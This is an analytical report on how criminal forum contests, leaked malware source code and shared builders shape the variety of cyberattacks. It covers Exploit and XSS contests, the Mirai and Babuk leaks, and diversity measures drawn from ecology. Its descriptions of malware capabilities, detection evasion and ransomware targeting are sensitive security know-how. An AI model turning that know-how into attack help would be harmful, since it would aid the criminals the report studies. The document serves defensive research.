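# How criminal crowdsourcing and AI affect the variety of cyberattacks

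## What is attack variation, and how is it measured?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, disrupt it, spy through it, or extort money from the people who depend on it. Most attacks use malware, or harmful software, and few attackers write their own from scratch. They buy it, rent it, copy it from one another, or adapt published or leaked code. Attack variation means the differences among attacks in how they look, what they do, whom they target and who is behind them. Criminals were producing plenty of variation long before AI models could write programs. Whether these models now add to it or make attacks more alike depends a good deal on what one counts.

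### Open calls, gangs, markets and leaks

In 2006 the journalist Jeff Howe described in *Wired* how companies had begun to give jobs to a large, undefined crowd through an open call, which he called crowdsourcing. A common example is Goldcorp, a Canadian mining company that put its geological data online and offered $500,000 to anyone who could find gold in its mines. More than a thousand people in 50 countries responded, and one of them found over $3 billion worth using techniques new to the industry.

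Goodman (2011), in *The rise of crime-sourcing*, a *Forbes* article that Big Think also carried in full, argued that criminals had learned to use crowds too. Goodman defined crime-sourcing as outsourcing all or part of a crime to a crowd, whether or not the crowd knows what it is doing. In one example, the hacking group LulzSec opened a telephone line for callers to nominate targets, and later said it had attacked eight of the suggested websites. In another, a Seattle bank robber advertised road-maintenance jobs on Craigslist and told applicants to come to the scene wearing the same outfit as the robber, so the police arrived to find a crowd of suspects.

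Some readers doubted that Goodman's term described anything new. In the comments under *Criminal Uses of Crowdsourcing* (2011), a Schneier on Security blog post that did little more than link to Goodman's article, "paul" asked whether Goodman was "slapping a bunch of unrelated things under a fancy new buzzword" and noted that black markets and criminal networks are centuries old. Another commenter, "pfogg", added that people were inciting distant strangers to crime before the internet existed. The same criticism applies to the word "crowdsourcing", since the law review article *Crowdsourcing Crime Control* credits Howe with "the term, if not the concept". The meaning of "crime-sourcing" also varied. Graham and Mehmood (2014), in *The Strategic Prototype "Crime-sourcing" and the Science/Science Fiction behind it*, used it for a fictional scenario that leads from crime to conviction, which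 is close to the opposite of what Goodman meant.

The complaint is justified for much of Goodman's list. One case is a phishing gang that gets its email addresses from a broker and rents a network of hijacked computers for 12 or 24 hours. That gang is a customer in a market now called crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and labour. The complaint doesn't apply to open calls, so criminal crowdsourcing is used here in a narrower sense, to mean an open call by offenders for others to contribute ideas, code or attacks, usually for money or status.

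An ordinary gang, by contrast, distrusts outsiders. Goodman notes that a Mafia recruit might need years of robbery and loan sharking to win the boss's confidence. In a market, the buyer knows what to order, and many buyers may end up using the same product. A leak involves no request. Strangers pick up the code, and whoever wrote it can't control how they use it. An open call is the only form in which the organiser names a goal without knowing who will answer or how, so it can produce something the organiser would not have thought of. Real cases mix these forms. For example, a contest winner may sell the winning tool, and a customer may leak it.

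### Samples, families and descendants

Security companies count samples. A sample is one malicious file. Analysts tell files apart by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so two files that differ by a single byte are two samples. Related samples form a family, which *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) defines as a set of variants from a common code base or a common builder (a kit that produces finished malware).

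*The Polymorphism Maze* (Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues, 2025) states that after decades of research the field still has no precise definition of a malware family, and that people generally expect a family's members to share authors as well as code. A descendant, meaning malware that one group builds from code another group published or leaked, shares the code but not the authors. One analyst may file it under the parent's name and another may give it a new name, so any later count of "new families" depends on which they did.

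Surface variation means that attacks look different but do the same thing. Allaple, for example, is a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. It writes many copies of itself onto each computer it infects, and the copies look different but all behave the same way. Functional variation means that attacks do different things, or do them to different kinds of target. *RawMal-TF* (2025) recounts that Emotet began as a trojan aimed at bank customers and later gained the ability to spread on its own, which gave defenders a new problem.

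Even surface variation is hard to measure, because the result depends on how strictly samples are compared. Many samples that fail an exact comparison are still closely related. Vitale and colleagues took 66,160 samples from 743 families, divided each Windows program into 12 components, and compared the samples within each family pair by pair. They counted a component as common to a family if it was byte-for-byte identical in at least three-quarters of the pairs. In 454 families, no component met this threshold. When they accepted near matches, only about 20 families had nothing in common, though they distrusted this result because the looser test missed important differences in small components. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), a study of reports on 4 million Windows files, likewise found similarities of 70 to 80% in the deeper parts of the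 files.

Unrelated malware can also look related. It often shares structure simply because its developers used the same tools, according to *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the same work. One "family" in the thesis's data, privateexeprotector, is a commercial product for protecting software, and the files under that label may well come from several real families.

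### What variety costs defenders

Defenders recognise attacks largely by their similarity to earlier ones, so attackers vary them. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018) explains that malware authors constantly alter files that belong to the same family and behave the same way, so that they look like many different files. As a result, Microsoft's scanners, which then ran on more than 600 million computers, had to check tens of millions of items a day. Machine learning has not solved this problem, and *MalTree* (2026) describes detection as still mostly reactive, with models that get worse as threats become less like the samples they were trained on.

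People have to examine the files that automatic systems cannot classify. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) studied the 1,261,882 previously unseen files that a large security company received on 18 November 2015. They kept the 172,612 ordinary Windows programs and classified 85% of them using antivirus labels, test runs on isolated machines, and grouping by similar behaviour. The other 26,192 needed manual analysis. Six professional analysts examined a selection of these, spending between 30 seconds and 90 minutes on each file. At that rate, one person would have needed more than 100 eight-hour days to examine them all, without studying the difficult cases in depth. Between 63 and 72% of the 26,192 files were probably harmless, so most of the work would have gone into files that were not malware.

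Variety also affects how useful organisations' warnings to one another are. Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*, a commentary from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, highlighted Verizon's finding that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to a single organisation. Sharing the fingerprint of such a file does little to help other organisations, because they will never receive it. Yet Verizon's *Data breach digest*, which drew on three years of the company's own investigations, found that few breaches were unique and that 12 scenarios accounted for over 60% of cases. These findings, both about a decade old, are compatible because a routine attack can use a unique file. A warning that describes how the attack happened can therefore still help other organisations.

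### Why counts of new samples mislead

Vitale, citing two security firms, reports more than 450,000 new malicious programs a day. This figure is far too high to use as a measure of criminal inventiveness. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) grouped samples by version of the underlying program and found, on average, 26 times fewer versions than samples.

Some of the apparent novelty does not come from attackers. About 3.6% of the samples that Vitale and colleagues first gathered were incomplete, probably because of collection errors. In the spybot family, 80 "different" samples were one original file cut off at different points. The 2015 intake also contained more than 200,000 firmware components, the low-level software that starts a computer, because VirusTotal, a shared service for scanning suspicious files, had just begun to analyse firmware and had asked companies to send it some. A chart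 of new files would have jumped that month without any action by criminals.

### The effective number of types

Counting families instead of samples is an improvement, but it gives a family with one member the same weight as a family with fifty thousand. Ecologists address the same problem with species by calculating the effective number of types, 1/Σp², where p is each type's share of the total. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains an effective number as the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse as the collection being measured. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) explains the sum of squares, Σp², as the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same type. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index, and political scientists use its inverse to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

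Suppose a company collects 1,000 samples, of which 900 belong to one family and 10 to each of ten others. The large family's share is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. Each small family's share is 0.01, which squares to 0.0001, so the ten together add 0.001. The sum is 0.811, and one divided by 0.811 is about 1.2. The collection contains eleven families but is barely more varied than a collection with only one. The table shows how different changes affect this number.

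| Collection | Samples | Family names | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in one family, 10 in each of ten others | 1,000 | 11 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus 9,000 altered copies from the large family | 10,000 | 11 | 1.0 |
| The first collection, with the large family split evenly between two names | 1,000 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 100 in each of eleven families | 1,100 | 11 | 11 |

Adding nine thousand altered copies of one malware family to a collection of a thousand samples multiplies the sample count by ten but lowers the effective number of families. Splitting one family between two names can double the effective number, even though the malware is unchanged. Antivirus companies often use different names for the same family, so Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues had to use a tool to reconcile the labels before counting.

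Their tool placed 118,605 of the day's files in 1,057 families. The worm Allaple accounted for 54,097 of them and the virus Virut for 16,328; both were more than ten years old. Based on the published sizes of the ten largest families, the effective number for that day is a little over four, regardless of how the remaining files are divided among the other 1,047. Without Allaple it rises to about eleven, so the day's figure largely reflects how much that one worm was copying itself.

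The formula's limitation is that it gives little weight to rare types. It belongs to a series of measures called the Hill numbers, and *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes that the higher a measure's order in the series, the less it responds to rare types. *BeDivFuzz* (2022), which applies the same measures to software testing, interprets order 0 as a plain count of types, order 1 as the number of typical types and order 2, which is 1/Σp², as the number of dominant types. For the collection of 1,000 samples, the three figures are 11, 1.7 and 1.2. A defender has reason to look beyond the order 2 figure, because a single novel attack on a hospital may do more damage than fifty thousand copies of an old worm but would hardly change 1/Σp².

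*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) also objects that Hill numbers assume the shares are known and ignore how similar the types are. Both objections apply to malware. The shares are uncertain because 54,007 of the Windows programs in the 2015 intake had no clear family label and drop out of the calculation, and because a family's share of the files that reach a security company is not its share of the attacks that reach victims. Similarity is ignored because ten descendants of one leaked program count as ten unrelated families if each has its own name.

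The effective number also depends on what counts as a type. If every distinct file is a type, the 1,000 samples have an effective number of 1,000. If each family is a type, the number is 1.2. If types are defined by function, and all eleven families steal passwords from the same sort of victim, it is exactly 1. A claim that attacks are becoming more varied therefore means little without a definition of the types.

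### One attacker or many

Most research on what AI models contribute to crime focuses on individuals. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. A single-actor evaluation tests what one person, team or model can do apart from any wider community. But some offenders hold contests, trade tools and pick up each other's leaked code, so the central question is whether a community can gain more, or less, than the sum of its members' individual gains.

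Testing offenders individually can understate or overstate how much a model adds to the variety of attacks across a criminal community. Suppose ten offenders each use a model to make one new tool. If the tools differ and the offenders share them, each offender ends up with ten, but a test of one person working alone would have found only one. If the model instead leads all ten to make much the same tool, adding up the individual gains gives a total of ten, although the community has effectively gained one. A defender who learns to recognise the first tool has then largely dealt with the rest.

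## What do contests on criminal forums produce?

Exploit and XSS, two Russian-language forums where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice, hold contests in which members compete for cash by posting articles about methods of attack for the whole forum to read. Wixey's *For the win?*, which the security company Sophos published in August 2023, is the most detailed account of the entries. It covers what was then the latest contest on each forum. Exploit's, in 2021, drew 35 entries, and XSS's, in 2022, drew 38, not counting ten that the administrators disqualified.

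### From trivia quizzes to calls for papers

The earliest contests were mostly for fun. ReliaQuest's *Competitions on Russian-language cybercriminal forums*, which covers 2005 to early 2020, describes a quiz about Exploit's own past, a $25 prize for the longest-standing member to post in a thread, and an iPad for the best graphic about the Russian-language internet. In 2013 an Exploit member who thought the forum's coding standards were slipping proposed a contest in which each entrant would put $10 into a pot. Other members were unenthusiastic, and although the contest went ahead, nobody announced the winners. Contests became popular only when administrators began to run them. In December 2015 Exploit's administrator offered $1,000 for the best article on a set subject, and by 2019 the prize fund had reached $10,000.

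Prize funds on XSS also grew. The security company SOCRadar puts the fund for the forum's second article contest at $2,000. The third, announced in December 2019, offered $15,000, paid for by REvil, a gang that used ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In 2022 XSS offered $40,000, up from $15,000 the year before, with a sponsor who used the name Alan Wake. Wixey puts the fund for Exploit's 2021 contest, which was about cryptocurrency, at $80,000, but Intel 471's *Call for crimes* (2021) puts it at $100,000 from the forum plus $15,000 from a member.

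By then the contests resembled security conferences' calls for papers. Entries had to be original, unpublished and at least 5,000 characters long on Exploit or 7,000 on XSS. XSS also excluded "boring theory". Members voted on the entries that met the rules, but Exploit's administrator kept the final decision, citing past cheating, and XSS gave more weight to the votes of its administrator and the sponsor.

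### Were the entries new?

All three winners on Exploit wrote about stealing login details, account data or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The honourable mentions ranged more widely, and one was a 50-page essay, unrelated to crime, on when to sell Bitcoin. XSS accepted a much broader set of subjects. Three themes made up half of its 38 entries, with eight tutorials on ways to attack or to find weaknesses, six entries on cryptocurrency scams and five on avoiding detection. Three of its seven winners wrote about Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for testing a network's defences that criminals often misuse.

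Wixey found "less innovation than we expected". Even highly placed articles often contained little new material, some were basic guides to public information, and the contests produced less original research than prominent ones in the security industry. Entrants were reasonably inventive in avoiding detection and in gaining more control over a computer they had already broken into, mostly by improving existing tools. The winning articles tended to be either simple with broad appeal or about techniques that readers could use, whether or not the techniques were new. Sophos' press release, *Criminal Community-Sponsored Contests Mirror Cybercrime Trends* (2023), said the contests were "helping to inspire new methods of attack", a stronger claim than Wixey's reading of the entries supports.

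The security company Trend Micro reached much the same conclusion. In *From Bounty to Exploit*, Sancho describes the winning articles as mostly hacking tutorials or summaries of well-known subjects, none of them close to groundbreaking. The two conclusions are not fully independent, because Sancho and Wixey both read the survey of weaknesses in payment systems that won the 2022 XSS contest.

Contest entries may also be a poor guide to what criminals can invent. Wixey suggests that attackers might keep their best research private because they can make more money by using it, and market prices make this plausible. Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026) reports that this legitimate contest paid $1,078,750 in 2025 for 28 previously unknown software flaws. That is about $38,500 per flaw, nearly as much as the whole $40,000 fund that seven winners shared on XSS. ZeroFox's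 *The Underground Economist* (2024), a bulletin from another security company, describes a seller on Exploit who asked between $45,000 and $150,000 for each of three such flaws. ZeroFox thought the offer was probably a scam, but a criminal who really had such a valuable flaw would have little reason to publish it for a share of a contest fund that size.

The voting may also have worked against originality. One XSS entry that Wixey calls "relatively innovative" proposed a way to keep networks of hijacked computers running when their control servers are shut down, but it was not among the seven winners. A losing idea in a company contest might go no further, but forum members post their entries where others can read and use even the losing ones.

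A contest full of new ideas would not necessarily make attacks more varied, either. Wixey and Sancho assessed articles, but neither traced one to an attack on a victim. Readers may ignore an entry, or many of them may adopt the same one. Suppose ten attackers each use a different method, so the effective number of types is 10. A contest then produces an eleventh method, and five of the attackers switch to it. Half of the attacks now use the new method, and the five other methods still in use account for a tenth each. The effective number falls to 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. Attacks could instead become more varied if a tutorial drew in newcomers who chose different kinds of victim.

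Sancho nevertheless considers the contests dangerous, because few gangs can afford a research department and a contest lets them use the whole community as one. Even a small change to a known method is valuable, at least for a while, if it gets past current defences. Sancho also expects that criminals who hold contests regularly will eventually find something major, and gives the example of the Maze ransomware group, which began to put more pressure on victims by publishing their stolen files on a leak site. Other gangs copied this simple idea, and it changed the whole ransomware business. The example is weak evidence about contests, however, since Sancho does not suggest that the idea came from one.

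### More attempts, less effort

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) studies the same question in legitimate contests, where a firm posts a problem to independent solvers and rewards the best solution. Adding entrants raises the chance that at least one solution is outstanding, but it also makes each entrant less likely to win, which gives them less reason to try hard.

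If each entry has a 2% chance of being exceptional, the chance that at least one of *n* independent entries is exceptional is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for ten entries and 54% for 38, the number in the XSS contest. If the larger field discourages people so much that each entry's chance falls to 1%, there is still a 32% chance that at least one of the 38 is exceptional. The ten-entry contest does better only if the chance per entry in the larger one falls below about 0.5%.

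Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. At each event, TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, gave every room in a division the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and scored the solutions automatically. The rooms differed in size, partly because some registrants did not turn up. This let the researchers compare groups that faced the same problem with different numbers of rivals, much as in an experiment. They counted each problem in each room as one contest, which gave them 9,661 contests on 645 problems, nearly all with between 15 and 20 entrants, and they adjusted for the entrants' past ratings.

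Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The extra attempts roughly made up for the lost effort.

The effect of adding rivals depended on the kind of problem. TopCoder classified its problems into 16 fields, such as geometry and sorting. About half belonged to a single field and usually had a standard solution. Each added rival lowered the best score on these problems by about 5.5 points. On problems that combined fields, where it was harder to know which approach would work, each added rival raised the best score by about 2.2 points. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that organisers should open a contest to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain.

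These scores measure how good the solutions were, not how much they differed. The closest thing to evidence about variety is a contestant's remark that "almost everybody solved it differently", made about a problem that combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened the problem produced a working solution.

A forum that asks for any new method of attack sets a much more open problem than TopCoder did, which should make having many entrants more useful. But the benefit depends on entrants working independently, and 38 people reworking the same public guides produce far fewer than 38 independent attempts. The forums' rules against copying help with this. TopCoder also had an objective test of which solution was best, whereas the forums rely on a vote that the administrators can override. TopCoder contestants had 75 minutes on a set task, while forum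 members have weeks to decide whether to write anything. The TopCoder results suggest that open calls can turn up better ideas on criminal forums too, but we can't tell from them how often.

### What forums and sponsors gain

Organizers have reasons to hold contests besides finding new ideas. Even at TopCoder, people competed for the status of a high ranking as well as for cash. Only about a third of the contests had cash prizes, and executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Employers such as Google and Microsoft also encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating.

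Criminal sponsors recruit in a similar way. REvil offered the most suitable finalist of the contest it funded a chance to work with the gang. Alex Guirakhoo, an analyst at the security company Digital Shadows, told Security Magazine in January 2020 that this was in effect a "cybercriminal internship", and that gangs could also use contests to poach members. In 2022 the XSS administrator told entrants that the sponsor might offer them a well-paid job. Sancho describes a November 2020 contest on Exploit in which a group offered two bitcoins, to be split among two or three programmers, and said it wanted to hire developers, not make a one-off purchase. A sponsor that wants to hire can be satisfied with a competent but unoriginal article.

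Contests are a form of publicity for the forums. ReliaQuest explains that a stock of useful articles attracts and keeps members. It may also encourage trade in the subjects discussed, and the forum earns commission on that trade. Contests also strengthen members' attachment to the site, and forums with a weak sense of community seldom hold them.

A sponsor's interests can narrow the range of ideas. When REvil funded the XSS contest, many members suspected that the gang had influenced the choice of topics. The administrator reported few entries in late January 2020, but ReliaQuest could not tell whether the sponsor had put members off or they were tired of contests after another one shortly before.

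LockBit, a ransomware gang that had sponsored forum contests, adapted the format to protect itself. In 2022 it offered rewards to anyone who found flaws in its malware or servers, and $1 million to anyone who could identify the manager of its affiliate programme.

### Contests since 2024

In December 2024, the forum XSS announced its tenth article contest, the first to list AI as a topic ("AI for blackhat", meaning AI for criminal hacking). Earlier that year, XSS had held a malware contest in which many proposals concerned avoiding detection. In April 2026, The Cyber Express reported an article contest on a newer forum, T1erOne, whose topics included using AI to help find software flaws. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) describes an article contest that Exploit announced on 22 August 2026, which accepted articles about AI-driven attacks but banned entrants from using AI to write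 them. AI was one topic among many in all three article contests. A group called TeamPCP held a different kind of contest in May 2026, offering a prize in connection with a worm's released code.

| Contest | Prize fund | Sponsor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, 2019 | $10,000 | None named | ReliaQuest |
| XSS, December 2019 | $15,000 | REvil | ReliaQuest |
| Exploit, April 2021 | $80,000 to $115,000 | The forum and one member | Wixey; Intel 471 |
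| XSS, March 2022 | $40,000 | Alan Wake | Wixey |
| XSS, December 2024 | $20,000 | "posterman" | ZeroFox |
| T1erOne, April 2026 | $10,000 | Reportedly cry0, a ransomware group | The Cyber Express |
| Exploit, August 2026 | $10,000 | None named | ZeroFox |

ZeroFox judged that the latest Exploit contest would very likely help spread advanced attack methods. It based this forecast on the contest's announcement, before the deadline for entries. Most of the articles that Wixey and Sancho read from earlier contests were not advanced.

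Prize funds have shrunk since 2021, and the decline began before police acted against XSS. The forum had halved its fund by December 2024. The sponsor of that contest was unknown, and ZeroFox expected less enthusiasm for it because trust had fallen across many Russian-language forums during the year. According to CyberScoop (2025), Ukrainian authorities detained the forum's alleged administrator in Kyiv on 22 July 2025 after a four-year French investigation, and officials from France and Europol seized its main web address. Hackread's *Cybercrime Forum XSS Returns on Mirror and Dark Web* (2025) reported that XSS was back at other addresses a day later.

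The XSS community did not recover as quickly. KELA's *XSS Forum After Takedown* (2025) reports that mistrust was widespread and that many users moved to DamageLib, a new forum with little activity at the time. A former XSS moderator launched another forum, Rehub, in August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber's *After XSS's shutdown, Rehubcom arrives. The Dark Web continues* (2025). In January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, a forum where ransomware gangs found partners. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) reports that RAMP's users scattered to Rehub and T1erOne, which had appeared within days of the seizure.

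Forums have continued to hold contests despite these disruptions. T1erOne opened its first contest less than three months after the seizure of RAMP, and ZeroFox lists Rehub among the forums that have held similar ones. But each contest is probably open to fewer people. XSS had more than 50,000 registered users at the time of the arrest, and any of them could enter its contests. T1erOne admits only people who can prove they have been active on other criminal forums or who pay $450.

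## How do leaked code and shared tools turn one attack into many?

Readers of a contest article still have to turn the method it describes into a working attack, whereas people can use leaked or rented malware immediately, even if they could never have written it. This helps explain why new malware samples far outnumber new inventions. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 107 million new malicious or unwanted programs in twelve months, and notes that many were variants of known malware. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) cites a study that sorted 23.9 million samples into about 17,700 families, an average of roughly 1,350 per family.

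### What published source code shows

Both teams worked from source code, the text programmers write before a tool converts it into a program computers can run. Copying is easier to see in source code than in the converted program, because conversion removes comments and many names and rearranges the rest.

In 2015 and 2016, Calleja and colleagues gathered code from virus collections, the code-sharing site GitHub, virus writers' magazines, malware exchange forums and file-sharing networks. They kept the 456 of 516 candidates that they could get to work. These dated from 1975 to 2016 and came from 428 families, so few were versions of one another.

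The search for shared code used two methods. A direct comparison of the text produced few false matches but missed copies in which someone had changed the names. A tool called Deckard compared the code's structure, so it could recognise renamed copies, but it also matched unrelated passages with the same structure. Deckard reported 7,655 matches among the 115 programs written in C or C++, and manual checks confirmed only 984 of them. The confirmed passages averaged 112 lines.

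In a sample of 200 passages of copied code, 160 either carried out the core of an attack, such as infecting a machine or spreading to another, or handled routine jobs such as reading files and opening network connections. The longest passage, at 22,709 lines, contained a tool for disguising programs. It appeared in both a worm and a botnet program from 2009 (a botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one person's control).

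It is less clear how the code got from one program to another. Programs that shared a passage usually dated from within one to four years of each other. Calleja and colleagues thought this could mean that the programs had the same author or came from cooperating groups. Some of the shared code came from legitimate software. When the researchers compared their collection with ten ordinary open-source projects, they found overlaps with four, and in three of those the overlap was a public file-compression library.

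Li and colleagues built a larger and more recent collection entirely from GitHub, with 6,032 Windows programs dated from November 2000 to February 2025. They searched for malware-related keywords in several languages, then looked at what else the same people had posted and at forks, which are copies of a project that other users make to develop it themselves. They threw out forks that changed only a description, a few settings or the names of variables. To trace borrowed code, they compared the C and C++ programs in their collection and in MalSource one function at a time (a function is a named block of code that does a particular job), then used dates to work out who had borrowed from whom.

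Some of the code was reused for many years. Later backdoors, keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and other malware contained code from viruses and worms written around 2000. One line of descent linked 13 programs from 1997 to 2025. Malware from 2010, 2016 and 2021 contained functions from XOR-USB, a program from 2009, and some of it kept the functions' original names.

People who reuse malware code also copy its mistakes. Li and colleagues looked at the 20 programs that reused the most code from Mydoom, a worm from 2004. Half of them contained the same two programming errors, compared with 6% of all the C and C++ programs in the collection. Such errors help analysts recognise related malware, and defenders can sometimes exploit them.

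Neither collection shows what share of all malware comes from borrowed code, because both contain only code that had become public. MalSource consists mostly of older malware. Of its 456 programs, 318 are viruses, and about 61% date from between 1995 and 2005. Calleja and colleagues also warn that code from sophisticated, targeted attacks rarely becomes public. Most of MASCOT dates from 2014 or later because GitHub shows only part of the results for any search. MASCOT also omits code that circulates only on criminal forums.

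MASCOT's family tree also depends on Deckard, a tool whose false matches can distort the tree, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In MalSource, 87% of Deckard's matches were wrong. Li and colleagues also excluded trivial forks, which would have shown how often people copy malware and change only the label.

### A family tree for device malware

Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues (2020), in *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware*, instead studied malware in circulation, using more than 93,000 samples that people had submitted to VirusTotal over three and a half years. All were built for connected devices such as routers and cameras. *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware*, Cozzi's doctoral thesis (2020), includes the study and gives the details.

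Only 363 of the samples predate the outbreak of the Mirai botnet in October 2016. In 2018, an average of 7,800 new ones arrived each month. Antivirus labels divided the collection into 90 families, but Gafgyt accounted for 50% of the samples and Mirai for 36%. The effective number of families was therefore about 2.6.

The researchers traced relationships within the families by comparing samples function by function, in 18.7 million pairings, and linking each sample to its closest relatives. They counted samples with the same set of function names as one variant, which gave more than 2,000 candidate variants of Gafgyt, Mirai and a third family, Tsunami. Renaming one function creates a new variant under this definition, so some of the 2,000 may differ only superficially. All three families had source code online, and a single Russian website held 76 versions of Gafgyt and 50 of Mirai. The researchers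 confirmed 240 variants across all families by matching samples to published source code.

About half of the samples (50.3%) matched some of the published code, but only 740 matched a published program completely. Cozzi takes this to mean that many malware authors start from leaked code and then change it. That is plausible, but they may change it less than the figures suggest. A partial match may come from a few borrowed functions, and a sample will not match completely if the exact version its author used never appeared online.

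Malware developers also borrowed code across families. Gafgyt shared 115 functions with Mirai and 189 with Tsunami. One of Tsunami's oldest variants had two methods of flooding a target with traffic, while a later one, Capsaicin, had 16 and used some of Mirai's code. Another Tsunami variant, Amnesia, could break into CCTV systems and check whether it was running on a researcher's test machine. These variants differed in what they could do, but the researchers also found an almost exact copy of one Gafgyt variant that differed mainly in how it cleaned up after itself.

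Individual variants did not last long. Confirmed variants of Mirai kept appearing on VirusTotal for about four months on average, those of Gafgyt for about ten and those of Tsunami for about fourteen. The Mirai figure is probably too low, because new variants were multiplying when the collection ended in 2018, and the latest ones had little time to reappear.

### Mirai, Babuk and LockBit

The Mirai malware became famous for flooding websites and internet services with traffic from hijacked devices. One such attack, on the internet company Dyn in 2016, disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit. Someone using the name Anna-senpai released Mirai's source code in September 2016, according to *Mining Function Homology of Bot Loaders from Honeypot Logs* (2022), weeks after researchers first described the malware.

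In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018) tracked versions of the Mirai botnet for the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 after Mirai's source code was released. By May 2018 they had collected more than 32,000 samples and identified over 1,000 control servers, the machines operators use to direct a botnet. The released code supported ten methods of flooding a target with traffic. Later developers added, removed and renumbered methods. Liu and Wang found 126 different combinations and treated each as a variant.

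Most samples stayed close to the original code, though. Liu and Wang also grouped samples more coarsely, by which numbered attack commands they accepted. The largest group, with 4,488 samples, accepted the same commands as the released code, and the second largest, with 3,890, accepted one more. These two groups made up 82% of the samples in the ten largest groups. The effective number of groups among those ten was about 2.9.

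Names were a poor guide to these differences. Developers often replaced the word "MIRAI" in the code with a name of their own, such as JOSHO, OWARI or Cult. Liu and Wang found samples under all three names that used the same encryption key and control server and had similar settings. These samples probably came from the same people, so counting names would have overstated the variety. Counting names would also have missed the variety among samples named MASUTA, which had 25 different combinations of attack methods.

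The total also depends on how a variant is defined. Cozzi, whose collection also ended in 2018, lists 386 candidate variants of Mirai, 57 of which were confirmed using source code. Liu and Wang count 126 for roughly the same period.

*MalTree*, a later paper, shows more precisely what Mirai's descendants inherited. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a family tree of 103,883 samples from 538 families, dated between 2010 and 2023. They checked which of 37 functions in Mirai appeared under the same names in its relatives. MooBot had 14 of them, including all those Mirai used to flood targets, and its developers had added new methods. Okiru was closer to the original but ran on a type of processor that earlier Mirai variants had not targeted. Both count as functional variation, since MooBot could do new things and Okiru could reach new devices.

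The same tree lists the malware Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, although Mirai contains scanning code taken from Bashlite. This method makes such mistakes easy because a tree gives each program one parent, and malware often has several. The researchers also found that some families, including Bashlite, changed more than ten times as fast as others.

Mirai's code was still spreading years later. News reports identified MooBot as a Mirai derivative in 2022. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline code footprints dont lie*, a 2025 paper, describes widespread code reuse among IoT botnets in general, with small changes that help them avoid detection.

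The Babuk ransomware gang first attracted attention in January 2021. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* reports that the gang's builder leaked in June 2021 and that one of its developers released the source code in September. The release included a version for ESXi, VMware software that lets one server run many virtual computers. A criminal who locks such a server can disable all its virtual computers at once.

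Few attackers seemed to use the leaked code at first. Then, between mid-2022 and mid-2023, ten ransomware families appeared with ESXi programs based on it, according to SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware*. The security company checked the connection by compiling the leaked code and comparing the result with each suspected program.

The developers of the ten programs had changed Babuk's code to differing degrees. Mario, which belonged to a group called Ransom House, had the same encryption functions as Babuk and was most distinctive for its long ransom note. XVGV looked for more types of file than Babuk did. A program linked to the Conti gang was more mature than Babuk, and Trend Micro found that Cheerscrypt's developers had customised the code. SentinelOne judged that groups with fewer resources were less likely to make significant changes.

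The leak let some gangs attack a new kind of target. Play, a ransomware group, had no known program for Linux (a category in which SentinelOne includes ESXi tools) until one based on Babuk appeared. Play's own attacks then became more varied, because it could lock servers as well as Windows computers. But its new tool was much like those of other groups that had used Babuk's code. A leak can therefore widen the range of targets each group can attack while making the groups more alike.

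The leak also helped some victims by allowing researchers to release a free decryption tool, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*.

The Babuk name has lasted at least as long as the code. Allender and Sirokova (2025), of the security company Rapid7, report that the name "Babuk Locker 2.0" began to appear on forums and Telegram channels early that year. Two groups, Skywave and Bjorka, claimed responsibility for major attacks, and other users called them scammers. The researchers investigated whether Babuk had returned or another group had taken its name.

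LockBit's ransomware builder leaked in 2022. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment company, says that LockBit's affiliates, the outsiders who carried out attacks with its ransomware, posted the builder deliberately. It also says that leaks from Babuk, Conti, LockBit and Chaos have led to more ransomware variants and more frequent attacks, and have made it harder to work out who is responsible. This finding covers all four groups together, so LockBit's share of the effect cannot be determined from it. In principle, a leaked builder should produce less functional variation than leaked source code, because users can choose among its settings but cannot easily rewrite the underlying program.

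| Leak | Who counted | Descendants | How much they differed | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code, September 2016 | Liu and Wang | 126 variants by May 2018 | Mostly close to the original, with some new attack methods and targets | At least six years |
| Babuk source code, September 2021 | SentinelOne | 10 families by mid-2023 | From near-copies to substantially reworked programs | Slow start, then at least until mid-2023 |
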